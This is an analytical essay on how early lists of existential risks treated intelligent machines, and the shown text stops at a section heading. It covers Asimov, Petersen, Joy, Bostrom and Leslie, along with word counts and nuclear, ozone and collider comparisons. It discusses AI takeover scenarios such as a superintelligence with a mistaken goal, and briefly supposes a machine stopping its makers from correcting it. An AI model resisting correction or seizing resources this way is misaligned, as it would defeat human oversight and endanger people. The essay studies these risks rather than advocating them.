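Asimov explained in his introduction that as the book moved through the classes, the disasters would become less cosmic but closer and more dangerous. Computers are the subject of the last of the book's 66 headed passages, so by his scheme they belong with the nearest dangers. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews agreed that the fifth class was urgent, along with thermonuclear war, but gave only overpopulation, pollution, scarce resources and war as examples.

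In *Vida y tiempo*, the Spanish translation of his essay collection *Life and Time*, Asimov went through a similar list in a few pages, judging most dangers by how much time we have. If the universe ever contracts, it will not do so for perhaps 25 billion years. The Sun has about eight billion years left. Catastrophic impacts are tens of thousands of years apart, which may give us time to set up a meteorite watch in space, like the iceberg patrol in the North Atlantic. He could make these estimates because astronomers and geologists had long records. Electronic computers were little more than thirty years old, so he had to look elsewhere for a precedent.

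### Computers and the decay of the mind

The passage on computers ends a chapter about the dangers of victory, which also deals with population, education and technology. Asimov began the passage by asking whether another animal species might catch up with us and take our place. Humans had overtaken the dolphin, which had a brain the size of ours millions of years before we did. But dolphins live in the sea and never developed technology, so the two species did not compete. He thought no animal could rival us for millions of years unless we used genetic engineering to make one more intelligent. The remaining possible rival was the computer, an intelligence that people had invented.

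Asimov gave figures for how quickly computers had improved. ENIAC, built at the University of Pennsylvania during the Second World War, cost $3 million, weighed 30 tons and used as much power as a locomotive. Anyone could now buy a computer for $300 that was twenty times faster and thousands of times more reliable, and used no more power than a light bulb. So far computers had only carried out simple operations, quickly and exactly as programmed. But some were beginning to correct themselves and modify their programs, which Asimov saw as a rudimentary kind of intelligence.

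He went on to describe a danger that does not require a hostile machine. Computers might take over routine mental work, and later perhaps less routine work. Human minds might then decay from disuse until people were no longer intelligent enough to properly operate the machines they depended on, and civilisation would collapse. This is why computers are in the fifth class. Machines that supplanted us would belong in the fourth, where Asimov had a chapter on conflicts between intelligent beings, but he did not discuss computers there.

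Asimov thought people had faced the same fear before. He thought experienced builders must have despised the first measuring rods, which let any fool work out what length of timber would fit. Bards must have been horrified by writing, since a ten-year-old who could read could recite the *Iliad* without having heard it.

The comparison works well for computers that do routine work. A measuring rod replaces a builder's judgment of length, but the builder still decides what to build. Neither the rod nor the alphabet is a precedent for a computer that also does less routine work and might take over that decision, a possibility Asimov himself had raised.

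Asimov gave a more useful answer earlier in the chapter, when he considered dependence on artificial wombs. He asked whether women's own reproductive organs would degenerate, so that humanity would die out if the technology failed. He thought they would not, because evolution is too slow. After a hundred generations of laboratory births, or 2,500 years at 25 years to a generation, women would still be able to bear children. By the same reasoning, relying on computers could not quickly make people's brains degenerate. But a skill can disappear in a single generation if nobody teaches it, so a society that relied on computers could still forget how to manage without them.

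Asimov was also unusually relaxed about the end of our species. Just before turning to computers, he wrote that evolution, with or without human guidance, might end humanity if the word meant only *Homo sapiens*, but he saw no reason to define it so narrowly. He suggested that colonists in space might evolve into dozens or hundreds of species over a million years. He thought this variety would strengthen the human family, and that changes in appearance and physiology would not matter if intelligence survived or increased.

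He was writing about living descendants. Someone who applied the same standard to machines would reach a view close to that of Moravec, who described robots as our children, but would first have to show that a machine could count as a descendant. Asimov's remarks about rival animals suggest another condition, since he thought humans would tolerate an equally intelligent species only as an ally against catastrophe.

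### Artificial intelligence as a trigger

Petersen counted good surprises as wild cards too, so inclusion on his list is little evidence of danger. According to *Wild Cards*, a wild card had to be fast, global and beyond the control of any single institution or person. Its examples include a global epidemic and a rapid transformation of Africa. Artificial intelligence appears only as a possible trigger, along with water scarcity, nanotechnology and contact with extraterrestrials.

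The test of speed probably explains this. Petersen did not count the movement of large numbers of American women into jobs in the 1950s as a wild card because society had time to adjust, even though it was a major surprise with large effects on families and the economy. In the item on artificial intelligence, the gap between humans and machines "narrows", which sounds just as gradual. Vinge's sudden singularity would easily pass the test, unlike Moravec's gradual succession.

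Petersen came closer to Vinge in his account of history. He claimed that each era of development, from single-celled life onwards, had lasted about a tenth as long as the one before, and that a 500-year age of enlightenment and industry was now ending. If the pattern continued, the next three eras would last 50 years, five years and six months, and all future eras together would last less than 56 years. Petersen did not calculate this total or connect the pattern with intelligent machines. He predicted only that the next two decades would reshape almost every aspect of life. The pattern is doubtful, because the historian decides where each era begins and can choose dates that fit.

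The adaptation leaves out the book's ranking of events by impact. Even a high rank for intelligent machines would not show that Petersen feared them, since free energy would also have an enormous impact.

He did at least want people to think about such events early, and his first rule was that thinking about a wild card is worthless once it has happened. He also believed that the more people know about a possible event, the less threatening it becomes, "because the solutions become obvious". This is reasonable for an asteroid, which astronomers can track and engineers might deflect, but much less convincing for machines that many people want to build. As Vinge had argued, governments may understand a danger and still race towards it.

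### "Robots take over"

Powell and Martindale divided their twenty disasters into eight natural ones, six that humans trigger, three forms of "willful self-destruction" and three attacks by a greater force. Robots are number 16, between global war and mass insanity. The numbering follows the order of the groups, so it is not a ranking.

Self-destruction is an odd heading for a robot revolt, because people who built robots that turned against them would have made a mistake. Powell and Martindale list other technological mistakes, such as grey goo and a black hole made in a particle accelerator, among the disasters that humans trigger. The heading better suits the second half of the entry, in which people choose to merge with machines.

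Their response to the revolt was "Yawn", followed by the joke about decades of films and still no smart robots. They also begin the asteroid entry by saying that a disaster is hard to take seriously after "the cheesy Hollywood treatment", but in the next sentence they insist that an object from space will certainly hit the Earth, and they go on to give sizes and frequencies. The robot entry contains no comparable facts. It includes Moravec's date of 2040 and his further prediction that machines may match human consciousness too and will merge with people into "postbiologicals". It also includes Minsky's prediction that people will download their brains into mechanical bodies and have access to almost unlimited information and experience.

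Both men looked forward to this. The entry quotes nobody who feared it, although Powell and Martindale cited two people elsewhere in the *Discover* list who worried about intelligent machines. They cited Leslie only for the idea of biological weapons aimed at one ethnic group, and Joy only for his fear of nanotechnology as a weapon, although Joy's essay, published six months earlier, had discussed robots at length.

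In Powell and Martindale's list, the entry on aliens gives the best account of how machines might displace us. They thought visitors might want the solar system's resources and brush us aside if we got in the way, as loggers do with beetles in a rainforest, or might wreck the planet by accident during a construction project. They considered these dangers greater than direct conflict. Moravec expected robot companies that needed land and energy to behave in much the same way. Powell and Martindale treated the threat from aliens more carefully than the threat from machines, although searchers had found no sign of aliens either.

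### Whether past failure means low risk

The joke about missing robots implies that we need not worry about smart robots, because people have predicted them for decades and none have appeared. That record is some evidence, and a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much. If each year from 1950 to 2000 counts as one of 50 failed attempts, the rule gives a 1 in 52 chance of success the next year. The chance that the next 40 years will all fail is 51/91, or 56 per cent, which leaves a 44 per cent chance of smart robots by 2040.

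The rule favours a high estimate, because it starts by assuming an even chance that smart robots will arrive in the first year. If a sceptic had started with a 1 per cent chance instead, the same method would still give 21 per cent by 2040. These figures depend heavily on arbitrary assumptions, and they concern only whether smart robots will exist, not whether they will take over. But 50 years of failure to build them do not by themselves justify indifference.

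The calculation also treats every year as an equally good test. Moravec would have disagreed, since he blamed the earlier failures on slow computers. Whether he or the sceptics were right, nobody should have expected smart robots by 2000, so their absence does not help us choose between the two views. Moravec's own failed forecasts are better evidence and give some reason to distrust his later dates.

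Powell and Martindale reasoned more carefully about particle accelerators. A panel of physicists had decided that a new collider on Long Island could not destroy the Earth, partly because it was far too weak to make a black hole. Powell and Martindale end the entry by writing, "We can always build a bigger accelerator." People could also always build a more powerful computer, and computers were improving much faster than accelerators. The nanotechnology entry even begins with the remark that a home computer is obsolete before its keyboard gets dirty.

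The comparison with virtual reality has the same weakness. When the first machines went on sale around 1989, journalists called them electronic LSD and said users might be enticed in and never come out. Sociologists worried that our culture or even our species would wither away, a worry similar to Asimov's fear that minds would decay from disuse. Then people tried the machines, found them about as enjoyable as playing Pac-Man "with a bowling ball taped to your head", and stopped talking about the danger. But the sociologists had been worried about a convincing illusion, and nobody had tried one. The clumsy headsets showed that the danger was not close, but not what people would do with a good one.

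In 2010 Powell revisited the twenty disasters and sorted them by likelihood. He no longer dismissed a robot takeover, but rated it "indeterminate" because the technology had made "only modest progress since 2000". He gave the same rating to a nanotechnology disaster, alien invasion, collapse of the vacuum, divine intervention and the possibility that life is a dream. The slow progress of that decade did not continue, and by October 2026 AI systems were doing some of the research on AI.

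Powell placed the accelerator accident in a different category, "possible but extremely unlikely", because cosmic rays more energetic than the particles in the Large Hadron Collider regularly strike the Earth without destroying it. That is good evidence of low risk. There is no comparable evidence for machines more intelligent than humans, so "indeterminate" was a more defensible verdict on them than either dismissal or a confident warning.

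Powell also gave the merger of humans and machines its own entry, titled "Information overload". He cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity would come in 2045. The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed this by comparing it with old predictions of domed cities and nuclear-powered cars. Those predictions probably failed in part because few people had much use for a domed city, whereas the demand for more capable computers was never in doubt. Powell rated the merger "indeterminate, but likely" because he thought it had already started. He therefore considered voluntary replacement more likely than violent replacement, whose likelihood he did not estimate.

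### Where the compilers left machines out

Powell introduced his 2010 list with a short history of popular fears: nuclear war in the 1980s, asteroids in the 1990s, bioweapons after the attacks of 2001, and finally plague, in the form of vampires and zombies. He did not include robots, although in his earlier list he had complained of seeing them in films for decades. These few lines of light journalism are not a survey of opinion, but they suggest that robot films had made the idea familiar without making it a leading fear. The "Yawn" of 2000 suggests that familiarity may have made it harder to take seriously.

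Petersen's omission is more informative. *Wild Cards* attributes the events "too big to let happen", which threaten advanced life, to nuclear weapons, industrial pollution, the population explosion, discoveries that could allow people to manipulate life, and comets or asteroids. Intelligent machines are not among these causes, but Petersen had not overlooked them, because he lists artificial intelligence earlier as a possible trigger. He may have meant the causes only as examples. If he meant them as a full list, he expected intelligent machines to change society a great deal but did not consider them a threat to advanced life. He would have been right in one respect even if machines replaced humans, since they could still leave the planet habitable for every other animal.

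## Bill Joy in 2000 and Nick Bostrom in 2001 give machines a larger place

Three years after Petersen's book, Joy named robotics as one of three new technologies that he thought might end the human race. He was an unlikely person to do so, because he had helped design three families of microprocessors without ever feeling that he was building an intelligent machine. Software seemed too fragile to him for that, and he thought computers clearly could not think.

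Joy dated his change of mind to autumn 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them. The philosopher John Searle, at the same table, replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Even if Searle was right, unconscious machines might still displace people. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record of building what he imagined.

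Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In the passage that troubled Joy most, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions become too complicated for people to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". The machines never seize power, and nobody decides to give it to them. Asimov had also worried about dependence on computers, but he thought people's minds might decay. In this passage, the system can become too complicated for people even if their minds stay as sharp as ever. Joy learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

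He found more of it in Moravec's *Robot*, which argued that robot industries would price people out of existence. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which disappeared within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. Joy quoted this as a warning, though Moravec had welcomed the robots as our children. Joy didn't think they would be our children, and he thought people who downloaded themselves into machines would probably lose their humanity too.

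### Why three technologies

Joy asked what was new about the dangers of the coming century. He answered that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, a criterion that excluded almost everything on Leslie's list. He wrote, "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". If a machine made one copy of itself every hour, and every copy did the same, there would be about a trillion after 40 hours.

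His other reason was that he thought the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so a small group or one person with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy still considered nuclear war a threat to the species, but he thought governments could remove that threat by keeping no more than 100 warheads worldwide.

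Both reasons apply well to genetic engineering, because organisms already copy themselves and a virus is small. They apply poorly to robotics, because a robot that built other robots would need motors, metals and computer chips, and chips come from some of the most expensive factories in the world. An intelligent machine could multiply as easily as a virus only if it were a program, but Joy dismissed this danger because he thought that runaway copying on a computer network could at worst disable the network.

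Joy expected intelligent robots to be possible by 2030. Until 1999 he had believed that chips would stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. Then a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy thought they would allow another 30 years of progress and computers a million times as powerful. A millionfold improvement is 20 doublings, or one every 18 months. Like Moravec, he moved quickly from fast hardware to intelligence, and he called going from one intelligent robot to a robot species "only a small step".

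Joy had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable. He concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things, and that a future full of intelligent machines would probably not turn out as its designers hoped. This is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's optimism. But if reliable software is that hard to write, programmers may also fail to produce an intelligent machine by 2030.

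### The odds, and what Joy wanted to give up

Joy took his estimates of the risk from other people. He reported that Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more, and that Kurzweil, a self-described optimist, gave humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving. Joy did not mention that Leslie's estimate covered five centuries. He also noted that the probability is substantially higher if one accepts the doomsday argument. This suggests that the 30 per cent could rise further, but Leslie had already included the argument in it. Neither Leslie's estimate nor Kurzweil's was specifically for the risk from robots.

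Joy considered two remedies before proposing his own. People could leave for other planets, but most would have to stay behind, and those who left might take the danger with them. They could also build defences, such as the shield of tiny machines that Drexler had proposed as an immune system for the living world. Joy feared that the shield might attack what it was meant to protect, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. That left what he called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

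Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by international conventions against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so the United States was safer not creating them. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous virus or a self-copying machine. The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Joy admitted that verifying compliance would be even harder for his three technologies, since companies were developing them for profit. Inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories and computer networks, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt an oath like that of doctors and to report colleagues who broke it.

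Joy did not say which research in robotics people should give up. That research is harder to single out than work on a forbidden virus, which someone can at least describe, because by his account the intelligent robot would come from faster chips and better programs, which millions of customers wanted for other reasons. He wrote that he would be obliged to stop his own work on reliable software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine that day coming.

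### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid replied to Joy in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). Joy had complained that humanity was heading into the new century with "no brakes". Brown and Duguid thought he saw none because he was looking only at the technology.

Forecasters had often made this mistake. In 1940 a physicist promised household nuclear power and cars with a reactor the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Genetically modified food had looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers, protesters and regulators intervened. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced hundreds of millions in costs when the maize contaminated other crops.

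These examples show that society can slow a technology that its makers need to sell. They offer little reassurance about Joy's main fear about genetic engineering, that somebody would make a plague, because a person who wants to kill people doesn't need customers. Companies do need to sell intelligent machines, but while shoppers could refuse modified maize and lose almost nothing, it would be much harder to refuse a machine that does your work better than you can.

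Brown and Duguid had a stronger answer to the fear of runaway copying. Thomas Malthus had assumed that population doubles every 25 years while food grows by a fixed amount, and calculated that by 2000 the population would be 256 times as large and the food supply only nine times. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, and the artificial replicators that engineers had designed could work only in carefully controlled conditions, so people could stop an escaped one by changing the conditions. Brown and Duguid also recalled that Malthus's error had helped to justify cruel laws against the poor, which shows that exaggerating a danger can harm people too.

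This is reassuring about an accident with grey goo but less so about robots, because people would supply the robots' electricity, spare parts and factories, and would want to keep doing so. Kaczynski's passage describes that situation, and Brown and Duguid did not discuss it.

Brown and Duguid mostly doubted that there would be intelligent robots. At a conference on humanoid robots in 2000, experts collectively gave the possibility that robots would "eventually displace human beings" a zero on a scale from zero to five. People who build robots know best what robots cannot do yet, but "eventually" sets no time limit, and Moravec, who also built robots, is unlikely to have agreed. Brown and Duguid added that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's command of language or common sense, though chatbots have since made that point much less reassuring.

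Brown and Duguid disagreed with Joy less than their reply suggests. They described his remedy as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work, and argued for new institutions instead. Joy had asked for individual refusal, but he had also asked for institutions to carry out inspections and enforce international agreements. Brown and Duguid also hoped that his warning would prove false because people had listened to it.

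### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom had talked to Joy about the subject but took a broader view. In the published paper, Bostrom thanked Leslie for comments and cited Leslie's "excellent book", Joy's essay and the *Discover* list. He also cited Vinge's singularity essay and two of Moravec's books in discussing the first superintelligence.

In the abstract of the May 2001 draft, Bostrom defined existential risks as threats that endanger "the survival of intelligent life" or could ruin the potential of "human civilization". The peer-reviewed version, published on 1 March 2002, refers instead to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and includes a note added after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The classes and ranking below follow the 2002 version.

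Bostrom named his classes of risk partly after T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". The classes depend on the idea of a posthuman civilisation, whose members would have far greater abilities and much longer lives than we do.

| Class | What happens | Part played by machines |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
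| Crunch | People survive but never become posthuman | None of the listed causes |
| Shriek | A posthuman world realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded mind, a flawed superintelligence or the owners of a superintelligence take over |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Uploads and machines compete until only the most productive remain |

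An upload is a mind copied from a brain into a computer. In the whimper, uploads and intelligent machines can multiply almost instantly, so competition changes them much faster than natural selection changes animals. Anyone who spends resources on valuable but unproductive activities, which Bostrom called "hobbies", falls behind those who do not. The activities that survive might not even involve consciousness. Leslie had raised the same doubt about computers that people chose as their replacements, whereas nobody chooses the outcome in Bostrom's scenario. Bostrom suggested taxing those without hobbies, much as Moravec had suggested taxing robot companies. He thought this would work only if a single authority could prevent anyone from escaping the tax.

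*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's definition sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" because it leaves out catastrophes that cause mass suffering but from which humanity could recover. That is a fair criticism where wars and massacres are concerned, but the definition made it easier to include machines. Earlier compilers had to explain how computers might kill everyone, while Bostrom could also include a future in which people live on under a machine that wastes their prospects. He later revised the classes, offering an "improved classification scheme" in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

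### The ranking of the bangs

Bostrom listed eleven bangs, roughly in order of how likely he thought they were to cause extinction:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. **Badly programmed superintelligence**
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo
7. Something unforeseen
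8. Physics disasters
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. An asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom left out supernovas and supervolcanoes as too unlikely to kill everyone, although Leslie had listed both kinds of disaster. He gave no probabilities for single entries and offered the order as a basis for discussion. Still, he was the first of the early list-makers to rank intelligent machines as more likely to end humanity than engineered diseases or asteroids. Some readers may doubt his judgement about the entries near the simulation shutdown because he ranked the shutdown so high.

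The fourth-place ranking also understates the role of machines in the paper, because it covers only sudden extinction. Bostrom ordered the other classes by probability too, and machines or uploads appear in the first two shrieks and the first whimper. He thought the shrieks had "substantial probability".

These dangers differed from the robot revolts in films. Bostrom considered a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability extremely unlikely. He suspected that people overestimate dangers that make good stories, and asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. *Discover* had also treated the robot revolt as a tired film cliché, but Bostrom replaced it with a different danger.

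Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. The paper gives no deadline for this figure, but he later restated it in *The Future of Humanity* as the risk "in this century". Bostrom's figure is not directly comparable to Leslie's 30 per cent because it includes ruined futures in which people survive. He also thought it a mistake to apply the doomsday argument to our actual situation, so the 5 per cent that Leslie started from is a better comparison.

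### A mistaken goal

In Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence, people ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. That person wanted the answer as a means to something else, but the programmers mistakenly made it the machine's highest goal. More computing power makes a solution more likely, and any matter can become part of a computer. Because the goal doesn't include sparing people, the machine can kill them without hating them or wanting to replace them.

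A wrong goal is not enough to cause extinction, since today's programs often do the wrong thing and people repair them. Bostrom added the condition that the machine's "enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power" to annihilate humankind. He did not defend this assumption in the entry. He came closest later in the paper, where he described an upload that keeps improving itself, as Good had expected machines to do, and may get far ahead of everyone else before they can catch up. He did not describe the machine resisting repair or deceiving its makers, though a machine able to kill everyone could presumably stop them from correcting it.

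### Comparison with Leslie

The comparison below uses Leslie's February 1996 article and only his third danger from computers, the replacement of humans. Joy and Bostrom wrote much less about computers causing accidents in existing systems.

| | Leslie | Joy | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Computers replace all humans, perhaps without being conscious | A robot species displaces humans, or people lose their humanity by merging with machines | Everyone dies, or the future is permanently much worse than it could have been |
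| Cause | Researchers who want it to happen | Useful products, competition and self-copying | A mistaken goal in a very powerful machine |
| Remedy | Better philosophy | Giving up some research | Building superintelligence before nanotechnology |

Bostrom's definition of the harm is more favorable to machines than Leslie's. It concerns intelligent life from Earth, so if conscious and flourishing machines replaced every human being, there might be no existential disaster. The definition also fits his own example badly. A bang is supposed to end intelligent life from Earth, but after the solar system has become a calculating device, one very intelligent thing from Earth remains. The example would be easier to classify as a shriek, the category in which Bostrom lists flawed superintelligence a second time.

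Leslie, Joy and Bostrom each trace the danger to different people. Leslie's researchers want humanity to disappear, so a good argument might stop them. Joy's engineers and customers only want better products, and each step seems sensible. In Bostrom's example, a single mistake could cause extinction, and programmers who love humanity could make it as easily as anyone else.

Bostrom's remedy was almost the reverse of Joy's. He thought that people probably could not prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that they could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He wanted superintelligence early because it could help to build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He was even prepared to support a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused regulation of nanotechnology. He proposed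 nothing comparable for machines, and referred readers to *Friendly AI*, a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, for the problem of machines' goals.

Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology holds only if hurrying does not make superintelligence much more dangerous. Suppose, to use invented figures, that superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk, or 5 per cent if a superintelligence is there to help. The chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, if nanotechnology comes first, and 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, if superintelligence does. But if hurrying raised the risk from superintelligence to 25 per cent, the chance would fall to 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71 per cent, slightly worse than with nanotechnology first. Bostrom wrote that people would have to face the dangers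 of superintelligence at some point "no matter what". He did not consider whether they would be better prepared if they waited.

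## How much attention AI received beside nuclear war, pollution and physics disasters

Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the causes of sudden extinction, but he did not always write much about it. *Extinction, Human*, his encyclopedia article that followed the 2002 paper, has 16 words on the danger, compared with 46 on nuclear war and 31 on physics disasters, which he called a lesser risk. A few lines in an older list are therefore poor evidence that its compiler did not take machines seriously. The older lists also had more on machines than one might expect.

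### Counting the words

The table gives the number of words on each danger in four short texts. The totals exclude headings, and a hyphenated word counts as one.

| Danger | Leslie's article, February 1996 | Leslie's abstract, 1999 | *Discover*, October 2000 | Bostrom's encyclopedia article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers or robots | 110 | 11 | 242 | 16 |
| Nuclear war | 43 | 4, shared with biological war | 72 | 46 |
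| Pollution and the ozone layer | 93 | 3, on ozone only | 181, on toxins only | None |
| Greenhouse warming | 100 | 6 | 191 | 13 |
| Physics disasters | 240 | 24 | 221 | 31 |

About 910 words of Leslie's 1996 article describe dangers, and 12 per cent of those words are about computers. Leslie wrote more than twice as much about computers as about nuclear war. Only the physics disasters got more words, and they are really two dangers, quark matter (107 words) and the collapse of the vacuum (114 words), with a short shared introduction. Pollution, ozone loss and greenhouse warming would also have more words than computers if they counted as a single danger.

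Leslie's 110 words include some on nuclear weapons and information systems, which don't require intelligent machines. The part on AI is 71 words, still more than he gave nuclear war. The next 31 words discuss whether computers would be conscious.

Powell and Martindale gave robots more space than global warming, toxins or the particle accelerator, but less than asteroids, which got 277 words. Their entry on global war has 173 words, but 101 of those are about biological and other weapons. The word count for robots also overstates the attention they got, because 79 words of that entry are about virtual reality and only 36, including "Yawn", are about the revolt announced in the heading.

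Leslie's book is harder to compare because the headings that Bracewell copied out for the Times Higher Education don't show how long each entry is. Of the 23 entries, computers, nuclear war, ozone, the greenhouse effect and pollution have one each, and physics disasters have two. The first chapter covers seven dangers, including nuclear war, and the second covers the other sixteen, including computers. Unless the second chapter is more than twice as long as the first, its average entry is shorter. The last chapter, on nuclear revenge, also discusses nuclear weapons. Nuclear war therefore probably got more pages than computers in the book, although it got fewer words in the article.

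### What length can show

A writer can be brief about nuclear war because readers already know about it. Schell (1982) devoted more than 230 pages of *The Fate of the Earth* to this one danger. By 1996, Leslie only had to point out that the bombs still existed and that poor countries were acquiring them. Hardly anyone had heard of the vacuum disaster, so he used 72 words to explain it, comparing a field to a ball trapped in a hollow and describing what would happen if an accelerator gave the ball a violent shove.

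This doesn't explain the length of the passage on AI. Leslie used its 71 words to report what researchers expected and what some of them wanted, without explaining how a computer could overtake a person or how computers could replace everybody. He may have thought readers could picture the machines for themselves. In March 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* introduced three new books on machine intelligence by reminding readers of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

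Powell and Martindale used fiction differently in their entries on the vacuum and on robots. The vacuum entry begins with Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*, in which a speck of "ice-nine" freezes all the water on Earth. They called ice-nine a satirical invention but wrote that a disastrous change of that kind was possible, so the novel helped them explain the physics. In the robot entry, which is slightly longer, they treated films as a reason to find the risk boring. Counting words can therefore refute the claim that AI was hardly mentioned, but it can't show whether a risk was presented as a warning or a joke.

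### The evidence for nuclear winter, ozone loss and pollution

The case for nuclear winter rested on the computer models of Sagan and his colleagues. They published the study in *Science*, so other researchers could replace an estimate, such as the amount of soot, with their own and rerun the calculation.

The nuclear winter models covered darkness and cold, but not whether humans would go extinct. Sagan thought the population would fall to prehistoric levels or lower. About twenty years later, Bostrom wrote in *Extinction, Human* that existing arsenals were probably too small to kill everyone, but that scientists poorly understood the effects on climate. The arsenals had also shrunk. Schell counted some 50,000 warheads in the world in 1982, while Powell and Martindale counted almost 19,000 active ones in the United States and Russia in 2000.

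Scientists had measured actual damage to the ozone layer. In 1985 three members of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the layer above their station had been thinning sharply each spring since the 1970s. Leslie still had to explain how a thinner ozone layer could cause extinction. He pointed out that people cannot protect the world's plants and animals with sunburn cream, and he worried most about phytoplankton, the microscopic plants that drift in the oceans. Powell and Martindale explained that phytoplankton provide oxygen and feed the animals at the bottom of the food chain. But nobody had shown that enough phytoplankton would die to cause human extinction.

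There was plenty of evidence on other pollution, but it mostly concerned harms short of extinction. Powell and Martindale reported that the American list of cancer-causing substances had reached 218, and that heavy metals from smokestacks had turned up in Antarctic snow. They described only one way such pollution could cause extinction. Theo Colburn of the World Wildlife Fund claimed that dioxins and similar chemicals imitate human hormones and might seriously reduce fertility, though Powell and Martindale admitted that many other scientists disputed her evidence.

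Leslie's case for runaway warming had a similar weakness. He wrote that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had rejected worst-case estimates to reach a consensus that would sway politicians, and he preferred the opinion of "numerous climatologists", none of whom he named. He reported the opinions of AI researchers in much the same way. But for warming he also described a mechanism. Warming releases methane from the ground and the sea floor, and the methane, which is some 30 times as powerful as carbon dioxide, molecule for molecule, causes more warming. A reader could look up measurements for the first parts of that chain.

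Moravec also had measurements, of the speed and price of computers over decades. In each case, someone compiling a list of risks had good figures for the first step towards extinction but had to guess at the last. A thinner ozone layer already lets in more ultraviolet light, but a faster computer is harmless in itself, so any harm from AI would come from later steps that nobody had measured.

### The collider and the Moon

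Physicists had studied the danger from their own experiments more thoroughly than anyone had studied the danger from AI. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could make the vacuum collapse. They compared accelerators with cosmic rays, fast particles from space that sometimes collide with one another. Some of these collisions had been far more violent than any that an accelerator of the time could produce, and the vacuum had not collapsed, so an accelerator that produced weaker collisions should be safe.

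Hut recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Vacuum Stability* that when he returned to the question in a later paper, he still found no reason to worry but wanted to know more about what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of. This matters because a heavy nucleus shares its energy among many protons and neutrons, so it collides differently from a lighter one with the same total energy.

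Fears of a physics disaster became public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing a new collider. The Center for Inquiry (2000) traced the alarm to a few articles in the popular press, and suspected that people had already been confused about what the machine did. Some feared that it would make a small black hole, or a strangelet, a lump of "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Siegfried (2002), in *Strange Matter*, lists the strangelet fear with two others from the end of the millennium, Armageddon and the year-2000 computer problem, and attributes it to the "more scientifically minded" worriers.

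John Marburger, the laboratory's director, asked for a report. Robert Jaffe and three other physicists wrote it, and a version appeared in 2000 in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, where it runs to 16 pages. They found that a strangelet could destroy the Earth only if four things were all true:

- Large strangelets are stable.
- Medium-sized ones last long enough to grow.
- They have a negative charge. Atomic nuclei are positive, so a positive strangelet would push them away and a negative one would attract them.
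- The collider can make medium-sized ones in the first place.

The physicists thought each of these unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason to believe the third or, especially, the fourth.

They relied on observation as well as theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, and some of those collisions resemble the collider's. If such collisions could produce a dangerous strangelet, one should have consumed the Moon long ago. The Moon's survival is better evidence than the Earth's, because nobody would be here to notice if a strangelet had consumed the Earth.

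To see how strong the argument is, suppose that the Moon has undergone a million times as many suitable collisions as the collider will produce in its working life (an invented figure). If the collider had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, one would expect about ten such disasters on the Moon, and its chance of escaping them all would be about 1 in 22,000. The Moon's survival would be unsurprising only if the risk from the collider were around one in a million or less.

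### Leslie's doubt

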